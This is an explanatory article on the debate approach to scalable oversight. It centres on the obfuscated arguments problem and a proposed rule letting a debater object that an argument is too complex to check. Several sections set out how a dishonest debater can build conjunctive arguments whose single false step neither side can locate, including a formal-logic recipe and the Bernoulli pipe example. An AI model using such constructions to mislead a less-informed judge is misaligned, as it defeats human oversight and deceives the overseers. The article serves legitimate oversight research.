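# Letting debaters object that an argument is too complex to check

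## How AI debate works, and why a false argument can be hard to refute

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer truthfully when people cannot check the answers themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, in the hope that over many debates honesty turns out to be the winning strategy. The method is part of scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to inspect directly.

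A simpler approach is to have people rate an AI system's answers and train the system on the ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and so has little reason to be right.

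Debate might do better because a second expert can object. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can win with a long argument containing a flaw nobody can find. One possible remedy is to let the honest debater object that an argument is too complex to check, and have the judge rule against that argument by default. How much this rule could achieve depends on how debate catches lies and why it sometimes fails to.

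### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules of AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other's lies pass. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they are equally strong. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

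An honest debater defends the correct answer, and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one. Training doesn't require a dishonest debater, because each system chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. Researchers assign a debater to be dishonest only when they want to test whether lying can win.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question in any given setting. They give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement can reverse the judge's opinion, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would reverse it again. The debaters follow a single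 line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices or the weather in February. A debater who switches to another line loses, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii.

In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit argued for different labels. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that had no other information. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the true label won 88.9% of the time. This result mildly supports the paper's central claim, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel and no argument ran beyond six moves.

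### How one path can test a whole tree

The full case for an answer is usually far larger than any debate. It forms an argument tree, in which the answer splits into subclaims that together imply it, and these keep splitting until the pieces, called leaves, are simple enough for the judge to check directly.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a short debate can deal with a huge tree. Alice claims that a certain number of primes lie below some very large number. The judge can test one number for primality but cannot test them all, so Alice gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in turn, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Each round halves the range, so a range of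 a million numbers takes about 20 rounds and a billion about 30.

Barnes and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. This rests partly on a second false claim, that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The second claim rests in turn on a third, that there are two primes between 5 and 10, when the only one is 7. To check the third claim, the judge only has to look at five numbers, 6 through 10.

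In the long version, the judge inspects one leaf out of a million and still learns something about all the others, because Bob wanted to reach a false leaf and knew the way. If Bob's best attempt ends at a true leaf, there was probably no false one to find. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, explained in an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a judge who had to choose the branches would be guessing every time, whereas the debaters know which accusation is real. A single transcript therefore counts as evidence only if the losing side was trying hard and playing well.

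How hard it is to find a flaw in an argument therefore depends on more than the argument's length. Bob can search a tree with a million leaves in 20 choices if he can tell at each branch which side contains the error. If he can't tell and picks sides at random, his chance of reaching a lone false leaf is about one in a million.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

The 2018 theory assumes that the debaters have the knowledge they need. Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and computer scientists usually treat such procedures as feasible. Four classes matter for debate, and each contains the ones above it in the table.

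| Class | What defines its questions | Who could supervise the answers |
|---|---|---|
| P | A procedure can find the answer in polynomial time | A judge working alone |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a procedure can check in polynomial time | A judge who reads one system's proof |
| MA (Merlin–Arthur) | As NP, but the checking procedure may toss coins and has a small chance of error | A judge who makes random checks on one system's proof |
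| PSPACE | A procedure can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | A judge who watches a debate between perfect players |

Debate reaches PSPACE because the debaters take turns. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some statement x convinces the judge H on the question q. If Bob may reply, she needs an x that still convinces the judge after every possible reply y, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier, and a polynomial number of turns covers all of PSPACE. One question in that class is which side can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice who could not answer that question can still watch two perfect players, check that their moves are legal and count the score.

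The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in debate gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters "arbitrary computational power", so optimal play may require a debater to find things that no actual machine could find. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the early protocols fail when the two debaters are equally powerful but have limited computation, as is the case for any two copies of a real model.

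### When neither debater can find the flaw

The counting game shows how the failure happens. Barnes and colleagues suppose that the debaters can count exactly only within short intervals. For longer intervals, the debaters use a rule of thumb that is right on average but slightly off in any one case. They also know the true total for one long interval.

Suppose the dishonest debater overstates that total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so that the count for each half is about 4 too high. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong, but the estimates are too inaccurate to reveal an error of 4, so the honest debater has to pick a half at random. The expected excess halves each round, and after ten rounds it is below one hundredth in the remaining interval. Counts are whole numbers, so if the rule of thumb is fairly accurate, the dishonest debater's last claim is very likely to be exactly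 right. The judge checks that claim and finds nothing wrong, even though there are errors somewhere among the other 1,023 intervals.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this failure the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a few flaws that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. It must be conjunctive, meaning that a single false step can invalidate it, and have so many steps that a search is unlikely to find a false one. Clever questioning cannot reveal where the flaws are, because the dishonest debater does not know either.

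Barnes and Christiano add that obfuscated arguments are a problem only when an honest debater with a long, sound argument cannot convince the judge that the opponent could point out a flaw if there were one. If the judge were convinced of this, the opponent's failure to find a flaw would be evidence that the argument is sound, and the judge could tell it from an obfuscated one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) calculates how much work the honest debater must do. Suppose a computation has a thousand large steps, each of which expands into a thousand smaller steps that a person could check. A debate that expands only one large step needs about two thousand steps in total, compared with a million for the full version. But if exactly one large step is wrong and neither side knows which, the honest debater has to expand all of them, which takes about as much work as the full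 version.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct such arguments. To defend an answer, the dishonest debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would bring up, and if it is false, assuming it should make the wrong answer easier to support. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer follows easily from them.

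The honest debater would attack the subclaim if it were obviously doubtful, or the step from it to the answer if it were obviously true. When the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, either choice is as likely to be wrong as right.

### Four leaves, one of them false

In formal logic the recipe gives an exact result. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater wants to defend. The notation A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Choose a statement A that is, for all either debater knows, as likely true as false, and argue:

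1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together these imply F, and the reasoning is valid. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. The honest debater knows this much and cannot say which. To defend the first claim, the dishonest debater picks another even-odds statement B, and to defend the second, a statement C. The tree now has four leaves:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
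- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 imply A, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 imply A ⇒ F, so every inference is still valid. Neither debater has the facts that determine which leaf is false.

| A | The other statement that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

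If A, B and C are independent, each leaf is false with probability one quarter. The dishonest debater can repeat the split at any depth by replacing a claim X with the pair Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on Y. The tree therefore has exactly one false leaf however far the splitting goes. Ten levels produce 1,024 leaves, and the honest debater can say only that any given leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. The dishonest debater does not have to build the tree in advance, because a debate follows only one path and each round needs just one new statement.

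The construction needs a steady supply of statements that neither debater can settle, because a debater who knew whether A was true would know which half of the tree to attack. It is also unrealistic in one respect, since a judge who knows less than the debaters could not settle leaves made out of A, B and C. The counting game does not have this problem. The judge can check any single leaf there, but there are too many to check them all.

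### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found the problem in experiments with people. Language models could not yet debate well enough, so people who knew physics well played the AI debaters, and people who knew little physics judged. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but hardly any calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

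Early judges, hired through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, often read carelessly. Barnes and Christiano later screened for people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, because they wanted judges who were attentive but weak in physics. The early free-text debates were still unreliable with better judges, even when very able people spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a phrase such as "the iceberg" sometimes to include the air inside and sometimes to exclude it. In response, the team required each round to narrow the dispute to one claim, and let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had gone since. Human players could only approximate this second rule.

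Debaters could still make obfuscated arguments under the new rules. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three of the puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. Somewhere in each tree, either a dishonest answer does not follow from the ones below it or it is plainly worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long.

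This evidence is weaker than later papers sometimes suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and take this as a sign that debates will tend towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan in 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written some obfuscated arguments and judged from them that a practised debater could produce them in general. Barnes was personally pessimistic but did not think this had to convince other people. The logical construction proves that obfuscated arguments can exist, but the physics debates don't show how often a debater could build one about an ordinary question.

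A debate about how far water squirts from two pipes shows what it is like to face a false argument that is hard to refute. Barnes played both sides. The honest side argued that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would drive its water further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the false step.

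A judge who compared the two cases as wholes might well have preferred the one about perpetual motion. But debate is supposed to spare the judge that comparison, which becomes hopeless when the subject is hard enough. Under the team's rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. An honest debater in this position knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be false, but cannot say which one, because each step seems probably fine.

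## What the complexity objection claims and what it changes

Under the ordinary rules of debate, an honest debater who cannot find the false step in an argument can either attack a step at random or let the argument stand. A complexity objection would also let the debater tell the judge that the argument should not count, because nobody could find a flaw in it within the debate even if it had one.

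### The rule, step by step

Call the debater who made the disputed argument the arguer, and the one who says it is too complex to check the objector. Either may be honest. The rule works as follows:

1. The arguer gives an argument for a claim.
2. The objector may attack a particular step, and the debate then continues at that step as usual. Otherwise the objector may raise a complexity objection against the whole argument.
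3. The arguer replies, either by trying to show that the objector would have found a flaw if there were one, or by offering a version that is easier to search.
4. The judge rules on the objection, without deciding whether the argument is correct.
5. If the judge upholds the objection, the default ruling follows, and the argument gives no support to its conclusion. If the judge rejects it, the objector has to name a false step or let the argument stand.

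Barnes did not play the debate about the two water pipes under this rule, but we can imagine how it would go. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that water squirts further from the left pipe. The debater argues that water moves faster in the right pipe, so the pressure is lower there, and the higher pressure in the left pipe drives its water further. To support these claims, the debater splits them into smaller ones about the widths and heights of the pipes and the speed of the water. Suppose the full argument has 200 steps and one of them is false.

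The honest debater objects that some step must be false, because a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but that all 200 steps look equally sound. The debate can examine only ten steps, and ten picked at random would have a 5% chance of including the false one.

The dishonest debater replies that every step uses a textbook formula, and that anyone who knows physics would have noticed a misused one. If that were true, the objector's failure to name a faulty step would count in the argument's favour. The judge cannot check the physics, but can ask how a debater would find such a mistake without going through all 200 steps. If the dishonest debater has no good answer, the judge upholds the objection and disregards the argument from Bernoulli's principle.

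The honest debater's argument about perpetual motion remains, and the dishonest debater may now object that it is too complex. The honest debater can reply that the argument has only a few steps, so an opponent has time to examine them all. If the judge had rejected the first objection, the honest debater would have had to guess a step, with one chance in 200 of naming the right one.

### Three claims an objector might be making

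An objector who calls an argument too complex to check might only mean that it is too long for the judge to read, which debate is already supposed to handle. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until their disagreement is down to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what all the words mean. Alice can't keep moving her accusation to other pages, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

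The debate might also be too long to follow. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can understand only three of a debate's hundred statements at a time. In theory, debate still works with such a judge, though they concede that real people might make more errors this way. The possibility of such errors is a reason to test judges, but it does not show that anyone has hidden a flaw.

An objection based on length alone could also hurt the honest side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions on which one side needs a more complex argument than the other. If a claim is true only when many features are all present, an honest debater must reveal every one to prove it, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A judge who rejected long arguments would reject the honest one even though it contains no mistake.

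A more useful claim is that even an expert could not find a flaw with the time and computing power available. This can be true of a very short argument. Barnes and Christiano give an example about RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, meaning none smaller than itself. Adjusted slightly so that either step could be the false one, the argument goes like this:

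1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to some number X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

If both steps were true, the number would be prime, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one step is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always pick the false half of the range would find the smaller prime after about a thousand halvings. The judge can read this argument in a few seconds, but no expert can say which step is false. The judge could never read all of the long proof, yet its flaw is easier to find because the debaters can narrow their dispute to a single inference.

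The objector might also be making a claim about evidence, namely that the lack of a demonstrated flaw is no reason to think the argument is sound. Let p be the probability the judge gave to the argument's being sound before the opponent replied, and let d be the chance that the opponent would have exposed a flaw if there were one. Assume that the judge recognises real flaws and is not taken in by invented ones. If the opponent exposes nothing, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

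p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

For a judge who started at 50%, this gives the following results.

| Chance that the opponent would have exposed a flaw | Judge's confidence after the opponent exposes none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 50.02% |

The bottom row shows a debater who picks branches at random in the ten-level tree built from formal logic. The judge learns almost nothing from this debater's failure and would be wrong to treat it as a sign that the argument is sound.

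If nobody could find a flaw even if one existed, then failing to find one proves nothing. A careless debater's failure also proves nothing, but a better debater might have spotted the flaw. If it were enough to say "my failure to find a flaw proves nothing", a debater could win objections by not looking. An objector therefore has to show that the search is hard for any debater of the same ability, which implies that failing to find a flaw isn't evidence that the argument is sound. Together these two claims answer an obfuscated argument, whereas a complaint about length doesn't, because such an argument can be short at every stage the judge sees.

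### What the objection leaves unsaid

When a debater names a flaw, the judge can test the claim that a particular step is false. A complexity objection claims only that the argument is too complex to check, so it gives the judge no particular step to test. The objection can be correct even if the argument has no flaw and its conclusion is true. It also differs from knowing about a flaw but lacking the time to explain it. The 2019 paper describes a dishonest debater who stalls with plausible arguments that each take many rounds to refute, until the judge runs out of patience. The honest debater in that case can say what is wrong but needs a longer debate.

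Objecting that an argument is too complex also differs from admitting ignorance about the question. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that judges should reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. But the honest debater in the pipe debate knows that the water squirts equally far from both pipes, and is ignorant only of where the opponent's argument goes wrong.

Upholding the objection also differs from declining to decide. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people about stories the judge had not read, and let judges report how confident they were in each answer. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so a judge who stayed at 50% gave both sides the same score, minus one. Upholding a complexity objection removes the challenged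 argument but leaves the other side's case in place. The judge may still end up undecided, but only after considering what remains.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has shown what it needed to show. In ordinary debate, the critic bears this burden. Irving and colleagues make it easy to meet in one respect, because the critic can win by exposing a flaw in a single argument, even if the opponent gave several. This lets a short debate stand in for a huge argument tree. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a debater in the classic protocols as losing if they cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument.

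Some newer protocols keep this arrangement. In the protocol from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), one debater works through a long computation and states, at each step, the probability that the next bit is a one. The opponent can accept the estimate or stop the debate to dispute it, in which case a verifier tests that estimate by sampling. If the opponent never stops the debate, the first debater wins. An opponent who is sure that something is wrong but doesn't know where has no way to use that knowledge.

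Once a judge takes up a complexity objection, the arguer has to show that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, which is less than proving that every step is true. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater relies on a test for prime numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can object that the proof contains a mistake somewhere, in almost the same words that the honest debater uses about the false argument. Barnes and Christiano think the honest debater might still persuade the judge that checking this proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the opponent would have found any mistake in the proof, and their failure to point to one is good evidence that it is correct. The dishonest debater can't make this case for the two claims on either side of X.

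The burden also depends on which argument is in dispute rather than on a debater's role. A May 2026 post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, recommends borrowing from American policy debate, where the team defending the proposition has to prove it. Under the complexity rule, by contrast, each debater carries the burden for their own arguments, and only after an objection, so both debaters in the pipe debate would carry it at different times.

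Michael and colleagues discuss a stricter approach for hard debates, in which the judge decides only when one side has given positive proof. They note that this loses some of the power of the original proposal, where a debater's failure to refute an argument could count as proof of it. The complexity rule would lose less of that power, because failure to refute an argument would still count whenever the opponent had a realistic chance of finding a flaw.

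The rule as stated leaves the penalty for a failed objection unspecified. If there is none, a losing debater has a strong incentive to object to everything. Barnes and Christiano faced a similar problem with debaters who kept returning the debate to the same question, and they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next. A penalty for failed objections could work the same way, but too large a penalty would deter honest debaters who were unsure of persuading the judge.

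### Where the idea comes from

No published debate protocol appears to contain the complexity objection in exactly this form. The closest is the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The estimator wins if neither debater can locate a flaw, so the burden is on the prover from the start. But the estimator never objects that an argument is too complex, and the judge never rules on complexity. The estimator expresses doubt about an argument by assigning low probabilities to its subclaims. The 2026 post and its comments propose several other rules, including a ban on new arguments late in a debate, but none is a complexity objection.

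The idea appears in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post. A reader noticed that in the post's argument tree about a ball on a string, the honest debater's probabilities spread doubt equally across every part, as they would for someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader suggested that the honest debater should open a second debate about whether the opponent's case hides a flaw that an equally competent expert cannot find. This is the complexity objection without a default ruling, since the reader did not say what should happen if the honest debater won the second debate.

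Barnes agreed that this was "the obvious next step" but doubted that it would work. An obfuscated argument may well look suspicious to an expert, but the problem remains if the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge. The expert might only have a feeling, from solving many physics problems, that this approach will get messy. Barnes returned to the difficulty in the 2021 interview with Filan, with the example of two debaters who disagree about method. One says that reasoning about energy gives the right answer more often than adding up forces, and the other reports the opposite experience. Neither has a logical argument, and the judge can't tell whose experience to trust without going back through the problems the debaters learned from.

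## How a judge could tell that an argument is too complex to check

A judge ruling on a complexity objection has to estimate the chance that the opponent would have exposed a flaw if the argument had one. The judge knows less about the subject than either debater and can't estimate this directly, so they need some sign of it that a layperson can assess.

### Long arguments and fragile arguments

Length is a poor sign that an argument is too complex to check, though it is the easiest to measure. Irving and colleagues observe that most long arguments are long because they branch into many subarguments. Even an argument that seems sequential can become a shallow tree if the arguer states what the first half establishes and the opponent chooses which half to examine. The debate then stays short if the opponent knows which half to choose.

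Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up parts of two honest argument trees for their physics puzzles. They had expanded less than half of one tree, and it already had about 30 nodes. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. A length limit that excluded dishonest trees of this size would also have excluded these honest ones.

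A judge could instead ask how many steps would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. Li and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from those she counts as supporting the claim, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this sensitive to single errors, even if he doesn't know which paper she has misdescribed.

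This comes close to a complexity objection that a judge could verify by arithmetic, but it also rules out sound arguments. Any mathematical proof fails if one of its steps is false, yet mathematicians can often find the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this weakness in their own protocol, which rejects some sound arguments of this kind because it cannot distinguish them from unsound ones.

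This would be a serious drawback in physics, where Barnes and Christiano found that their honest arguments were also fairly conjunctive. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Small doubts add up over many steps. If 30 independent steps must all be true and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be 74% sure of the conclusion. If the judge is 96% sure of each, that falls to 29%.

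### Checking leaves at random

A judge could also ignore the debaters' choices and check some leaves at random. Take a tree with ten levels and two branches at each split. It has 1,024 leaves, and suppose that exactly one is false. A judge with time for 100 leaves has a chance of 100/1,024, or about 10%, of finding the false one. If all 100 turn out to be true, a judge who started at 50% should now believe the argument with probability

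0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.902) ≈ 0.526.

A hundred checks have moved the judge from 50% to about 53%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check about 910 leaves, nearly the whole tree.

The same 100 checks tell the judge much more about a robust argument, which fails only if many leaves are false.

| False leaves needed to sink the argument | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Judge's confidence after a clean check |
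|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 10 | 64% | 74% |
| 102 (a tenth of the tree) | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that unless debaters have some better way to find flaws, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for a random search to work. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

More checking helps only while the tree is small enough. A model trained to imitate the judge could check all 1,024 leaves, but then the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves. At 20 levels, if only one leaf is false, 100 checks have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

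Choosing which leaves to check doesn't help either, unless the judge knows something about where errors tend to be. Li and colleagues prove a limit for any checker who learns about leaves only by asking for verdicts on them. Suppose a tree has ten levels and both branches of every split must be true. For any checker who asks for verdicts on 100 leaves, there is a false argument whose chance of being accepted differs from the true one's by at most 100/1,024, or about 10%, which random checking also achieves.

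The random check is therefore most useful as a starting point for ruling on the objection. An opponent with no idea where the flaw is could still find it 10% of the time. An arguer who wants the judge to use a higher figure has to explain how the opponent could have searched better than at random.

### Proving that ignorance is justified

The 2018 proposal to reward justified ignorance deals with a related problem. Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate, and a debater who must answer anyway may mislead the judge. In the debate about holidays, Alice could instead say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

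A debater who admits ignorance has to justify it, because "debate is useless if an agent can successfully admit ignorance to any question". Irving and colleagues imagine, for example, a debate of 100 moves about who wins a game that may last longer. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle the question. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong; otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on later moves.

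A game can last a long time without its late moves mattering. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games that differ in one number. In both, Max wants the final number to be high and Min wants it to be low.

| Max's first move | Min's reply | Result in the first game | Result in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | First option | 7 | 7 |
| Left | Second option | 2 | 2 |
| Right | First option | Max moves again and picks 5 or 1 | Max moves again and picks 5 or 1 |
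| Right | Second option | 4 | 10 |

The debaters disagree about whether best play leads to a result of 4 or less, and they may play only two moves. In the first game, Min can answer a move to the left with 2 and a move to the right with 4, so two moves are enough to prove the claim. A third move is possible but makes no difference, and a debater who pleaded ignorance would lose.

In the second game, Max moves to the right. Min can end the game at 10, which disproves the claim, or give Max another move. Min chooses the second option, and the debate runs out of moves before Max can pick 5. Max has shown that the answer depends on a move that the debate was too short to include.

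This test measures an argument's depth, but an obfuscated argument is hard to refute because the honest debater doesn't know which leaf to visit. The argument with 1,024 leaves is only ten levels deep, so the debate can reach any leaf in ten choices, and the judge can check it. An honest debater who said that the debate would run too long would be wrong and would lose. Choosing a leaf isn't difficult in the small games, because Max and Min can work out their best moves.

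The warning about ignorance also applies to complexity objections. If judges upheld every objection, no argument of any size could win. Irving and colleagues add that researchers can measure only part of this problem. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice a debater who should have pleaded ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Similarly, researchers could count the complexity objections that judges upheld without knowing how many of the rejected ones were correct.

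### RSA-2048, where outsiders know the search cost

The judge needs to know how much computation it would take to find a false step, and in a few cases, such as RSA-2048, an outsider can find this out. In the earlier example, the honest debater could identify the false step only by learning where the number's smaller prime factor lies.

The honest debater can show that the number is not prime without knowing its factors. One way is to use Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if N is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Any other remainder proves that N is not prime. For N = 15, the power is 2^14, or 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can do the calculation for RSA-2048 with about 2,000 squarings, and the proof of the theorem fits on a page.

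Finding the factors is far harder, and a judge can learn this from published factoring results without understanding the mathematics. RSA-2048 is named for its length in binary digits, or bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. That was still the public record on 1 December 2026, when the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same general method.

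The judge can therefore treat the two arguments differently. In the interview with Filan, Barnes called it "kind of obvious" that finding a mistake in the primality proof is easier than finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano think that judges could learn to recognise arguments like the dishonest one and ban them.

Even here the judge's estimate could go out of date. Google DeepMind's AI agents have made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast and practical way to factor large numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the rumour but said that some AI companies may have undisclosed cryptography results (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*,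 2026).

This matters for debate because the debaters may know methods that the public doesn't. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the honest one has a secret way to factor large numbers and would have found any false step. The judge can ask for proof, and the dishonest debater can give it only by factoring another large number that the judge chooses. If the debaters are copies of one model, this proof gains the dishonest debater nothing, because the honest one probably has the same method and can use it to find the false step.

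### Physics, where the judge has only a feel for the method

Most subjects have no public record of failed searches. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy", because arguments about energy are generally simpler than arguments that work through the mechanics. This is a judgement about how hard a mistake would be to find, since a simpler argument has fewer places where one could be hidden. But Barnes had no such feel for quantum physics and didn't know which ways of arguing about it would be reasonable. Debate is meant for subjects that the judge doesn't understand, and those are the subjects where a feel for the method would help most but a judge is least likely to have it.

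Barnes and Christiano looked for other features that might reveal an obfuscated argument, such as the debater giving an argument that differs from their real reason for holding the belief. But honest debaters also do this. A physicist may reach an answer through shortcuts and instinct, and then must either defend the instincts to a layperson or build a longer argument without them. Barnes and Christiano thought they could make obfuscated arguments that were indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics question they had studied.

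A judge also cannot assume that experts would have noticed a mistake. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. A proof that many able readers have accepted is more likely to be sound, but they may still have missed a flaw.

### A simpler argument for the opposite answer

In the pipe debate, the honest debater had a simpler argument, about perpetual motion, for the opposite answer. An argument like this is good evidence that the disputed conclusion is false, but weaker evidence about whether the disputed argument is too complex to check.

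Suppose the argument about perpetual motion persuades the judge that the argument from Bernoulli's principle has only a 10% chance of being sound, and the honest debater then fails to find a flaw in the Bernoulli argument. The judge's confidence in that argument should rise to 11% if the debater had a 10% chance of finding a flaw that existed, and to 53% if the chance was 90%. The judge still has to estimate how hard a flaw would be to find, because an opponent's failure to find one they should have found is evidence against the simpler argument too.

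A simpler argument can also be the wrong one. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 has two steps, while the honest argument needs more once it includes a proof that the primality test works. In the debate about holidays, "Bali is warmer" is simpler than an explanation of passport delays. A short rival argument deserves extra weight only if an opponent could have found its mistakes, which again depends on how much searching that would take.

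### Debating the objection itself

If the judge can't estimate how much effort the search would take, the debaters could argue about it. Barnes and Christiano used a similar method called meta-debate. A dishonest debater can make a series of true claims that together give a false impression, and an opponent who is allowed to attack only one claim has no good target. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater could choose that question and explain why the overall impression was misleading.

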